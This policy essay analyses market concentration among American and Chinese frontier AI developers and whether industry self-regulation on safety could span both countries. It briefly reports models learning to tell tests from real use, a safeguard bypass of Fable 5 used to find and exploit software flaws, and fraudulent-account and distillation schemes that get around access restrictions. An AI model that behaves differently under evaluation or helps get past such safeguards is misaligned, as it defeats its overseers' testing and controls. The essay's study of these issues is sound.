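# One frontier AI industry or two: concentration in the United States and China, and whether safety norms can cross between them

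## What industry self-regulation requires, and who the developers are

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They can write, program, analyse images and work through scientific problems. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, are mostly in the United States and China, and each country's developers form a bloc subject to one government's laws. Much of what these companies do about safety rests on their own promises. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some safety practices legal requirements, but that most risk management remains voluntary.

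Industry self-regulation means rules that firms in an industry set for themselves and apply to one another, with or without government encouragement. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines the term broadly in *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 schemes. Under its definition, firms may write, monitor and enforce the rules alone or share those jobs with a government. A policy that one company writes for itself and nobody else applies is weaker than industry self-regulation.

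Video-game ratings are an example of industry self-regulation in which a government agency exposed weak enforcement. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, which belongs to the games industry's trade association, rates games in the United States and Canada, including the "M" rating for players aged 17 and over. Participation is voluntary, but publishers who take part sign contracts that bind them to the board's advertising rules, and the board can fine violators up to $1 million or revoke a rating. Nearly every game sold in shops has a rating, partly because a rating satisfies requirements set by retailers and console makers. But when the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sent children aged 13 to 16 into shops alone in 2000, 85% of them managed to buy an M-rated game. The board responded to the agency's reports by setting up a council of big retailers, and by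 2013 the share had fallen to 13%.

### Why a small number of firms can help

The OECD makes the usual argument that when a few firms cover most of a market, they reach consensus more easily, enforcement is simpler, and cheating is easier to spot.

Accidents are another reason. After the deadly gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies found that the public and investors did not distinguish much between them. Andrew King, a professor at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, and a co-author studied share prices after successive accidents in the industry. The school's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that shares in companies with related operations fell in the following days, no matter who was at fault. Nuclear operators drew the same lesson from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. "The industry knows we sink or swim together,"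 one official says in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

The more firms an industry has, the smaller each firm's share of the benefit from preventing accidents. Suppose an accident at any firm costs the industry L in lost sales, new regulation and public distrust, spread evenly over n firms. A safety measure that lowers the probability of an accident by p is worth pL to the industry, but the firm that pays for it recovers only pL/n, so a self-interested firm will spend no more than that. This limit is a fifth of the measure's value to the industry if there are five firms, and a fiftieth if there are fifty. The firm that has the accident usually suffers more than the others, which raises its incentive somewhat but does not eliminate the shortfall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, argues that this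 free-rider problem applies to AI developers too.

That paper also describes a problem that would remain even if every firm were altruistic. In the unilateralist's curse, several well-meaning actors judge separately whether a step is safe, and one actor's misjudgment is enough for a harmful step to be taken. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmful step to be safe, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 23% for five developers and 51% for fourteen. The 5% is invented for illustration, and developers who read the same research will not err independently, but having more uncoordinated developers still creates more chances for a mistake. The paper proposes that firms police each other or share information, ideally before the industry has an accident comparable to Three Mile Island.

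Sources disagree on whether self-regulation works better with few firms. Tasman Asia Pacific's *Analysis of market circumstances*, a consultant's study for an Australian government taskforce, concluded that it works best with relatively large numbers of competing firms selling similar products, and that where economies of scale leave a very small number of firms dominant, they are more likely to use joint rules to soften competition. The taskforce's findings, in the Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances*, also record the Australian Consumers' Association's opposing view that self-regulation suits a small number of large players such as banks and insurers. The two views are partly compatible, because a small group can more easily agree on safety and, for the same reasons, on keeping newcomers out. Training frontier models has very large economies of scale, so the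 consultant's concern deserves weight.

The taskforce also found that self-regulation is most effective where problems are clearly defined and there is no high risk of serious or widespread harm. By that test, frontier AI looks like a poor candidate however many firms there are. Nuclear power is a counterexample, although its industry body works alongside a government regulator. The OECD's position is more conditional. It holds that the graver the potential harm, the higher the coverage and compliance a scheme needs.

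### Four conditions

Four conditions for self-regulation recur in this literature and serve as tests for frontier AI: there are few firms, they can see what the others are doing, breaches can be penalised, and no strong rival is outside the agreement.

Mutual visibility means that each firm can tell whether the others are following the rules. The American nuclear industry went furthest in achieving this. After Three Mile Island, its utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their plants. Chief executives face questions from their peers about what they have done and how they will improve. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, a nuclear consultant says the oversight process "goes well beyond" the federal regulator's. He is sympathetic to INPO, but the article also cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute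 of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

AI models are harder to inspect than reactors in at least one respect. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a developer can miss a dangerous capability in its own model, and even more easily in a competitor's. Tasman Asia Pacific expected self-regulation to be least effective for this type of product, which is highly complex and has harms that neither sellers nor buyers understand well.

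*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models while they are running rather than during training, rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four governance scenarios. Three of the measures it considers fail outright under self-regulation, because a company's attestation means little without a trusted third party to verify it. Self-regulation has an advantage on only one measure, monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The ratings are low partly because the study's definition of self-regulation excludes consortia that set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors. According to the study, such bodies could raise the ratings.

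The best evidence on penalties comes from the chemical industry. In response to the Bhopal disaster, its American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to accept. At first the programme had no effective outside inspection and no way to punish companies that ignored the codes. King and Michael Lenox studied it in 1999 and found that members performed worse environmentally than non-members and were cutting toxic emissions more slowly. The industry then added third-party verification and a system for disciplining members that lagged. Later research suggests that these changes helped, according to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

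Investors trusted Responsible Care more than the emissions data warranted. After the programme began, an accident at one company did less damage to other companies' share prices, even though King's other research had found that the programme neither attracted more responsible firms nor made its members improve. King worries that such schemes earn "undue credence" with regulators and the public. A commitment with no penalty for breaking it can be worse than none if outsiders stop watching the companies because of it.

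Penalties also carry legal risk, because companies that jointly punish a competitor may break antitrust law. This is why effective programmes tend to rely on outside pressure, particularly from campaigning organisations or a government that threatens to legislate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests insurers as another source of pressure. If the law required developers to carry insurance, the insurer could become the central body through which the industry regulates itself.

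The remaining condition concerns companies that have not joined. In 1985 the Direct Marketing Association, an American trade body, began a free list for people who did not want telemarketing calls. It could discipline only its own members, and the government eventually judged the scheme ineffective and wrote a binding rule. Even INPO now has this problem. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, but E&E News reported that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining. Outsiders avoid the cost of compliance while still benefiting from the industry's good reputation. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, a paper on trade-association programmes, points out that such free riding may lead members to leave and eventually bring a scheme down.

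National borders make the problem harder. Tasman Asia Pacific gives the example of Australia's drug manufacturers, whose code barred them from promoting prescription medicines to the public on their websites. Australians could still read the same kind of promotion on foreign sites, which the code did not cover. Tiny outsiders may not matter much, but outsiders do matter if they can take customers from the members or cause the accident the members are all trying to avoid.

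### The developers

Fourteen companies make up the two blocs, five American and nine Chinese. They release new versions of their models every few months but keep the series names for longer.

| Developer | Bloc | What it is | Leading model series |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | American | Maker of ChatGPT | GPT |
| Anthropic | American | AI company founded by former OpenAI staff | Claude |
| Google | American | Search and cloud company | Gemini |
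| Meta | American | Owner of Facebook and Instagram | Muse, successor to Llama |
| xAI | American | AI company founded by Elon Musk | Grok |
| Alibaba | Chinese | E-commerce and cloud company | Qwen |
| ByteDance | Chinese | Owner of the video app Douyin | Seed |
| Tencent | Chinese | Owner of the messaging app WeChat | Hunyuan |
| Baidu | Chinese | Search company | ERNIE |
| DeepSeek | Chinese | AI company focused on research into its core models | DeepSeek |
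| Moonshot | Chinese | Start-up with Alibaba as a lead investor | Kimi |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Chinese | Spin-off from Tsinghua University | GLM |
| MiniMax | Chinese | Start-up building text, image and video models | MiniMax |
| StepFun | Chinese | Start-up working mainly on models that combine text with images, audio or video | Step |

Both lists involve some judgement about which developers to include. In the summer of 2025, Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, ranked 19 Chinese labs by their contributions to openly available AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team came top, with Moonshot and Z.ai close behind. ByteDance and Baidu placed much lower, but the ranking measured open releases, not raw ability. Nine of the 19 labs are in the table. The other ten include Xiaomi and Huawei, both large companies with the resources to move up. On the American side, an undated copy of the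 *Membership* page of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own non-profit safety body, lists Amazon and Microsoft but not xAI.

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

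A single product can involve both open weights and distillation. Skywork, a Singaporean company on the Interconnects list, built a reasoning model on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had made by training an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series on the outputs of its own R1. Chinese developers also copied open release from one another. StepFun and MiniMax both began with closed models and started releasing open ones after R1 came out.

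Five firms is a small number and nine is not large, so each country's group may satisfy the condition of few firms. Together, the fourteen firms form 91 possible pairs, 45 of which join an American developer to a Chinese one. The two groups may still fail the other three conditions as a pair. That depends on whether a developer in one country can see what a developer in the other is doing, whether either bloc can penalize a company in the other for a breach, and whether each bloc is the strong rival outside the other's agreement.

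## How concentrated frontier AI is in each country and in both together

A count of five American developers and nine Chinese ones gives the smallest start-up the same weight as Google. Measures of concentration correct for this by weighting each firm by its share of sales, usage, computing power or, with more difficulty, capability. How concentrated frontier AI appears depends heavily on which share is used.

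### Two measures, and how to pool them

The four-firm share is the combined market share of the four largest firms. It is easy to read but does not show how that total is divided among them. The four-firm share is 80% when four firms have 20% each, and also when one firm has 77% and the next three have 1% each.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) separates these cases by squaring every firm's share before adding:

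H = a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²

A monopoly scores 1 on the index and n equal firms score 1/n, so dividing 1 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. If the remaining 20% of each market belongs to twenty firms with 1% each, the first market scores 0.16, equivalent to about six equal firms, and the second scores 0.60, equivalent to fewer than two.

The index is also a probability. Pick two dollars of sales at random, and H is the chance that both went to the same firm. This makes it simple to combine two blocs. Suppose bloc A holds a share s of the combined market. Both dollars fall in A with probability s², and given that, they went to the same firm with probability H_A. Both fall in B with probability (1−s)², and the same reasoning applies with H_B. If the dollars fall in different blocs they cannot have gone to the same firm, since no firm belongs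 to both. So:

H = s²·H_A + (1−s)²·H_B

In an invented example, bloc A has an index of 0.30, equivalent to 3.3 equal firms, and bloc B has an index of 0.20, equivalent to 5. If A has three-quarters of the combined market, the pooled index is 0.5625 × 0.30 + 0.0625 × 0.20 = 0.181, equivalent to 5.5 equal firms. If the blocs are the same size, the pooled index is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.125, equivalent to 8.

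Both results are lower than either bloc's own index. Pooling shrinks every firm's share, and because the index squares shares, a firm whose share halves contributes only a quarter as much. The pooled industry can be equivalent to at most the sum of the two blocs' equivalent numbers of firms, which is 8.3 here, and it reaches that maximum only when A has 40% of the market. Once A has more than 80%, the pooled industry is more concentrated than B alone. As either bloc's share of the market approaches 100%, the pooled index approaches that bloc's own.

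The formula assumes that the two blocs sell in one market, which is partly true. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI trade conference by Graylin, Triolo and two colleagues, describes a Chinese market where text models earn little and developers get a growing share of their revenue from abroad. Abroad, these developers compete with American models for the same customers.

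### Revenue

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, which made its finances unusually visible. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*). American rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing but not of the half-year figures.

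Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, are listed in Hong Kong and also publish results. Z.ai had first-half revenue of 953.9 million yuan, or about $140 million, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. MiniMax reports unaudited revenue of $116.6 million (MiniMax, 2026). Anthropic took in more than sixty times as much as the two combined.

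All three are growing so fast that half-year totals are soon out of date. Companies therefore quote a run rate or annual recurring revenue, which usually scales up a recent month's income to a full year. For August 2026, Z.ai's was $1.6 billion (Caixin, *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元*, 2026) and MiniMax's was $800 million (Caixin, *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元*, 2026). Such figures are an uncertain guide to a full year's revenue. Z.ai's is nearly six times what its first half would imply for a year, and J.P. Morgan analysts expect 5 billion yuan, roughly $700 million, for the whole of 2026, according to a note cited by The Standard. Anthropic's run rate has a similar weakness, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter.

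OpenAI's revenue is the hardest to establish. The Standard puts its annualised revenue at more than $25 billion "earlier this year". In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion.

| Company | Measure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Company filing, audit required |
| Anthropic | Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Company filing, audit not required |
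| Anthropic | Run rate, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Press, unnamed source |
| OpenAI | Annual recurring revenue, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Press, unnamed sources |
| Z.ai | Revenue, first half of 2026 | About $140 million | Company-stated |
| Z.ai | Annual recurring revenue, August 2026 | $1.6 billion | Company-stated, via press |
| MiniMax | Revenue, first half of 2026 | $116.6 million | Company-stated, unaudited |
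| MiniMax | Annual recurring revenue, August 2026 | $800 million | Company-stated, via press |

Measured by revenue, pooling the two countries barely changes concentration. Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly equal run rates, so an American bloc of just those two would have an index of 0.50. When Z.ai and MiniMax are added, the American companies hold 98% of the four-company total, and the index falls only to 0.48.

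This calculation leaves out several large developers. Google and Meta sell AI as part of much bigger businesses, so their model revenue is hard to isolate. If Google, Meta and xAI together had a quarter of American revenue (an invented figure), split evenly among them, the American index would drop to about 0.30.

The Chinese total is also too low because it omits developers such as ByteDance, which sells access to models through its cloud unit, Volcano Engine. The unit set a 2026 revenue target of over 10 billion yuan ($1.45 billion) for that business and then raised it, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026). But even if the missing Chinese developers earned five times as much as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, the American share would still be about 90%, without counting any of Google's revenue.

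The 2025 figures show the same pattern. Lizzie Li, an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, estimates that the whole Chinese market for models sold through public clouds was worth 3.07 billion yuan that year, about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue.

### Usage

Developers and cloud companies measure usage in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. IDC counts the tokens that Chinese businesses use through public clouds. Volcano Engine had 49.5% of them in 2025, Alibaba Cloud 28% and Baidu 10%, according to World Journal's *AI推理需求爆發 中企搶建Token工廠 火山引擎市占奪冠*. Those three shares give an index of 0.33. The remaining 12.5% can add at most 0.01, since no other company has a larger share than Baidu. The market is therefore about as concentrated as one with three equal firms.

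The market was just as concentrated in the first half of 2025, when Volcano Engine had 49%, Alibaba 27% and Baidu 17% (Yicai Global, 2025). Baidu's fall to 10% for the full year implies a second-half share of only about 7%, but the index barely moved because squaring the shares gives so much weight to the leader.

These shares are for platforms, which often serve other companies' models, so a token that Alibaba Cloud sells may come from a model that Alibaba did not train. Open-weight models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot run on many clouds, and SiliconFlow, fourth in the IDC data, is an independent company that specialises in running models. The index of 0.33 measures concentration among sellers of access, and concentration among developers could be higher or lower.

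IDC's count also leaves out most use of Chinese models. Cheng's *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market*, which is generally favourable to the company, notes that the count excludes ByteDance's own apps and the use of models inside its other businesses. IDC's total for 2025 comes to about 5 trillion tokens a day. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* reports a much larger figure from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. CAICT put all daily use at about 500 trillion tokens in June 2026, nearly four times the level of December 2025. That implies well over 100 trillion a day at the end of 2025, a gap with IDC's figure too large to be explained by rapid growth during the year.

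Companies that run models on their own machines are missing too. CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026) describes this private market, which government bodies and large enterprises favour, as far more fragmented than the public cloud.

One company also dominates consumer AI apps in China. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 158 million and DeepSeek 123 million, according to figures from the analytics firm QuestMobile reported in Yang (2026), *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*. All stand-alone AI apps together had 546 million users, fewer than the sum for those three, because many people use several. CIW's *China’s AI app market has one leader and one stalled challenger* therefore warns against converting app totals into market shares, and an HHI built on them would mean little. The totals do show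 reach, though, and about 77% of people who use any stand-alone AI app use Doubao. Between June and September, Doubao gained some 37 million users while Qwen and DeepSeek each lost several million.

The most widely circulated figures for the two countries together come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reports that OpenRouter processed 172 trillion tokens in the week of 5–11 October 2026. Chinese models handled 86.7 trillion and American models 19 trillion, which leaves 66 trillion unassigned to either country. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone handled 41 trillion. Global Times, a state newspaper, presents the ranking as global, but OpenRouter is a single intermediary whose users can easily switch to cheaper models. Its data also exclude large customers who buy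 directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Price explains much of the difference between these token shares and the revenue figures. Global Times reports that, on CAICT's standardised basis, typical foreign models launched in 2026 cost 117.8 yuan and Chinese models 13.46 yuan. At those prices, American models would account for about two-thirds of the spending in the OpenRouter week, with only 18% of the tokens assigned to either country. This is a rough estimate, because the models people choose on OpenRouter are probably cheaper than average.

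### Computing power

Computing power would be a valuable measure of concentration for safety purposes, because training a frontier model requires a great deal of it. But comparable data on shares are scarcest for this measure.

The closest Chinese figures cover sales of computing. Omdia, another market-research firm, put China's AI cloud market at 56.7 billion yuan in 2025, of which 69% was rented infrastructure such as AI chips and storage. Alibaba had 38.1% of the total market, Volcano Engine 20.4%, Baidu 9.4%, Tencent 6.3% and China Telecom's Tianyi cloud 5.9%, according to UDN's *阿里雲火爆 市占第一名…去年衝上38%*. The top four firms together had 74%, and the index is 0.20 to 0.21, about what it would be if five firms had equal shares.

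Omdia and IDC both studied Chinese AI clouds in the same year, but Omdia ranked Alibaba first and IDC ranked ByteDance first. Omdia counts money and includes infrastructure, whereas IDC counts tokens, which ByteDance sells cheaply. KrASIA's *Who leads China’s AI cloud race?* found that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu all claimed first place in 2025. A single market share for a Chinese AI company is therefore unclear unless the market it refers to is named.

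Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The article also cites a New York Times tally of agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Anthropic's spending in those six months exceeded Omdia's figure for the entire Chinese AI cloud market in 2025, which converts to about $8 billion.

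That comparison overstates the difference between the countries. The Chinese market has grown since, and Alibaba and ByteDance do not buy from themselves at market prices. Chinese developers also train abroad. According to Graylin and colleagues, frontier training in China still relies largely on advanced Nvidia chips that developers reach through offshore partners because of American export controls. Data on Chinese clouds therefore omit some frontier training.

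### Capability

The four-firm share and the HHI don't apply to capability, because test scores do not add up to 100% as market shares do. One can instead ask how many developers are close to the leader and how far behind the others are. The capability gap is usually measured as the time one group takes to match the other's earlier results on the same tests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. Neither figure measures the gap between China and the United States, although people often use such figures that way.

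Epoch's estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. People confuse the two comparisons because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. But Meta's Llama series was open and American, and Alibaba has kept some of its recent models closed. If the best Chinese model is closed, a comparison of open and closed models counts it in the closed group, which is ahead. The British estimate compares countries, but only for two models and one kind of work.

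The gap between two models can differ from task to task, even within cybersecurity. Z.ai says its GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of finding security flaws in code but lagged on more complex tests of exploiting them, according to The Standard.

Moonshot claims that hardly any gap is left. On 24 October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it says "matches or approaches the strongest closed-source models". It reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Global Times. These are Moonshot's own figures, published on launch day, and a developer can choose which tests to publicise. They are reason to treat estimates from May as possibly out of date, but not yet to think the gap has closed.

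All such comparisons also depend on release dates. A developer that finishes a model and holds it back for months looks less advanced than it is, so the gap between publicly available models may be quite different from the gap between the models companies have internally.

The number of frontier developers therefore depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count. A three-month cut-off excludes the two Chinese models in the British tests, while an eight-month cut-off includes them. Most shared risks from AI do not disappear in five months, so the wider cut-off seems more sensible for deciding whose safety practices matter.

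### Consolidation among Chinese developers

If the Chinese bloc is shrinking to a few companies, agreement within it should get easier. Graylin and colleagues think this consolidation is well under way. Exhibitors showed more than 100 models at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and Graylin reports that the number had "fallen dramatically" by July 2026. He gives no figure for 2026, and companies can stop exhibiting models but keep training them, but several other signs also suggest that the bloc is shrinking.

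Some Chinese companies that used to train their own models have pulled back. Chinese media and investors once grouped six start-ups as the "AI tigers". Two of them, Baichuan and 01.AI, did not appear in the 2025 Interconnects ranking. 01.AI now mainly helps businesses use DeepSeek's models, according to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, a study of more than 6,000 entries in China's official registry of generative AI. Skywork has also stopped training models from scratch and now adapts other companies' models.

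The registry's total is a misleading measure of concentration, even though it has thousands of entries and private companies are in the lead. Qian explains that a company must register a public service even if it merely adapts or deploys another developer's model. Local governments also pay for entries, and one Shanghai district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. New filings by frontier developers slowed in 2025, which she thinks probably reflects consolidation, though the registry does not record new versions of a model already on it. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* reports 10,740 Chinese companies working on large models, agents, robotics and related fields, but very few of them train anything near the frontier.

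Chinese prices are also weakly consistent with consolidation. In 2024 Volcano Engine priced its models 99.3% below the prevailing level, and rivals followed. Cheng argues that companies without its scale risk losing money when they match such prices. The average Chinese price almost doubled between late 2025 and 2026, which could happen if weaker sellers were leaving the market. But prices also rose abroad and demand was surging, so the increase alone is weak evidence of fewer competitors.

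The number of leading Chinese companies has not clearly fallen in the same way. The five most-used models on OpenRouter in October 2026 came from five Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent. In the summer of 2025, Interconnects placed the last three below its top two tiers, and Xiaomi's models looked like they might be a research sideline. Consolidation in China seems to have removed many companies that were never close to the frontier while leaving perhaps ten that are, with some turnover among them. Those ten are the companies that matter for self-regulation.

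### Which measures matter for self-regulation

The HHI is directly connected to the free-rider problem. If the loss from an accident falls on firms in proportion to their sales instead of evenly, a firm with market share a recovers only the fraction a of what its safety spending saves everyone. The industry average of that fraction, weighted by market share, is a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ², which is the HHI. In the invented example, the average firm in bloc A recovers 30% of the benefit when an accident hurts only its own bloc. If accidents hurt both blocs and A has three-quarters of the combined market, the average across firms in both is 18%.

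Revenue is the right measure here because it is what the firms stand to lose. Whether to pool the blocs depends on how customers and governments would react to an accident. If an accident at a Chinese developer led American customers to distrust only Chinese models, each bloc would face its own losses and its own index would apply. If they distrusted AI in general, the pooled index would be better. On current revenue, the choice barely affects the average, since the American companies dominate either way. But it matters a great deal for a company like MiniMax, whose small share of a combined industry would give it almost no financial reason to protect the others.

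The unilateralist's curse depends on how many developers have models capable enough to do serious harm, not on their market shares. A developer with 1% of sales adds only 0.0001 to the HHI, yet it can release a dangerous model as easily as a company with half the market. Counting both countries together can only raise the number of such developers. DeepSeek is the clearest example of why market share is a poor guide here. Graylin and colleagues describe it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, so it would barely affect an index based on revenue, although its models are among the most widely used in the world.

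Usage is a better guide to who could enforce a rule. Volcano Engine and Alibaba Cloud handle more than three-quarters of the tokens in IDC's count, so a joint refusal to host an unsafe model would limit Chinese businesses' access to it. If the model were open-weight, customers could still run it on their own machines.

Information about computing power can help firms see what their rivals are doing. Anthropic's prospectus publicly discloses what the company spends and has promised to spend on computing, but much less is public about training that a Chinese company does on rented chips in a third country.

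The measures differ most on whether either bloc could safely ignore the other. An agreement among American developers would cover nearly the whole industry by revenue but miss most of the activity by tokens on OpenRouter. For safety, capability should decide the question, because a model's power to cause harm does not depend on what its developer charges. According to the available estimates, the best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, which is too small a gap for either country to treat the other's developers as minor outsiders to its agreement.

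## What separates the American and Chinese industries and what connects them

Competition authorities have a standard test for whether customers would switch from one group of firms to another, and it works for safeguards as well as prices.

### Would customers switch?

Competition authorities define a market by imagining that one firm controls every product in a group, such as all American models, and permanently raises prices by 5 or 10%. If so few customers leave that the increase is profitable, the group is a market of its own. Otherwise, the market also includes the products that customers switch to.

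The break-even point depends on the profit margin. Suppose a fraction m of the price is left after the cost of serving a customer, and the price rises by a fraction t. Profit on each remaining sale goes from m to m + t. If the firm loses a fraction x of its sales, the increase pays when (1 − x)(m + t) > m, which simplifies to:

x < t / (m + t)

With a hypothetical margin of 50%, a 10% price increase raises profit if the firm loses less than a sixth of its sales. A safeguard usually brings in no extra money from the customers who stay, so t is zero and any lost sale reduces profit. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping users' data for 30 days to catch misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy counts against the company with customers, and that many users found the model's safeguards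 too broad.

Few Chinese consumers could switch to an American chatbot if every Chinese one became more expensive or more restrictive. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and Chinese law requires public AI services to register first. But some people get around such barriers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that offer access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts, including one network that had more than 20,000 accounts at once. The traffic included ordinary customer requests, which suggests that customers stay away more because of the barriers than by preference.

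American businesses can buy AI models from either country. Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Chinese models cost far less, so a company that still pays for American ones presumably wants something the Chinese models lack, such as greater ability or fewer security worries, and is unlikely to switch over a 10% price increase. It has a stronger reason to switch if a safeguard blocks its work. For example, a security firm whose requests Fable 5 keeps refusing could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, if that model is good enough for the job.

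No event has properly tested what American businesses would do if every leading American model got worse at once. For almost three weeks in June 2026 no customer could use Fable 5, but they could all fall back on Anthropic's older models or on OpenAI's.

Developers in third countries can probably switch between American and Chinese models most easily. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that start-ups and research institutions around the world have adopted Chinese open models as an alternative to Silicon Valley's. The large Chinese lead on OpenRouter is consistent with this, though some of its users are American. But limited supply can make switching harder. Moonshot stopped accepting new users days after releasing Kimi K3 in July because it was so short of computing power, the Russian news outlet The Insider reports in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой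 мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Since K3 is open-weight, other companies can host it for the customers Moonshot turns away.

People who want to misuse a model care less about price than about avoiding safeguards. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and several weaker American models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could show how to exploit the same one. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was arguing that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. The tasks were also routine, so the result is little evidence about attacks that only the strongest models can carry out. But if a Chinese open-weight model can do a task, a safeguard on an American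 model may only lead attackers to use the Chinese model instead.

### The barriers

The US Commerce Department restricts the computing power that Chinese developers can get. Since 2022 companies have needed a licence to ship China the Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI. Chinese developers could still rent such chips in other countries, so on 19 November 2026 the department extended its controls to data centres anywhere in the world.

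According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the new rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Digitally linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting one cluster between sites. The rule also covers a foreign company that rents the chips and trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the Commerce Department will judge applications case by case.

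The limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report. That is very little for a frontier developer. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At a plausible sustained rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 750 H100s would take a little over two years to do that much work.

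American developers also turn away Chinese customers. Anthropic, citing national security, withholds Claude from China and from Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI restricts access too, and it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

China's registration rules would keep most American chatbots out even if their makers wanted to enter. An American company would have to register its service with the authorities and comply with strict content controls before offering it to the Chinese public. The requirement does not apply to universities or companies that use a foreign model internally, so it does not prevent them from studying or distilling American models.

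The US government restricts Chinese models mainly through procurement bans, which stop government bodies from buying the models but leave private businesses free to use them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the government had no blanket ban and had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation.

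The US government has also blocked foreign access to American models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

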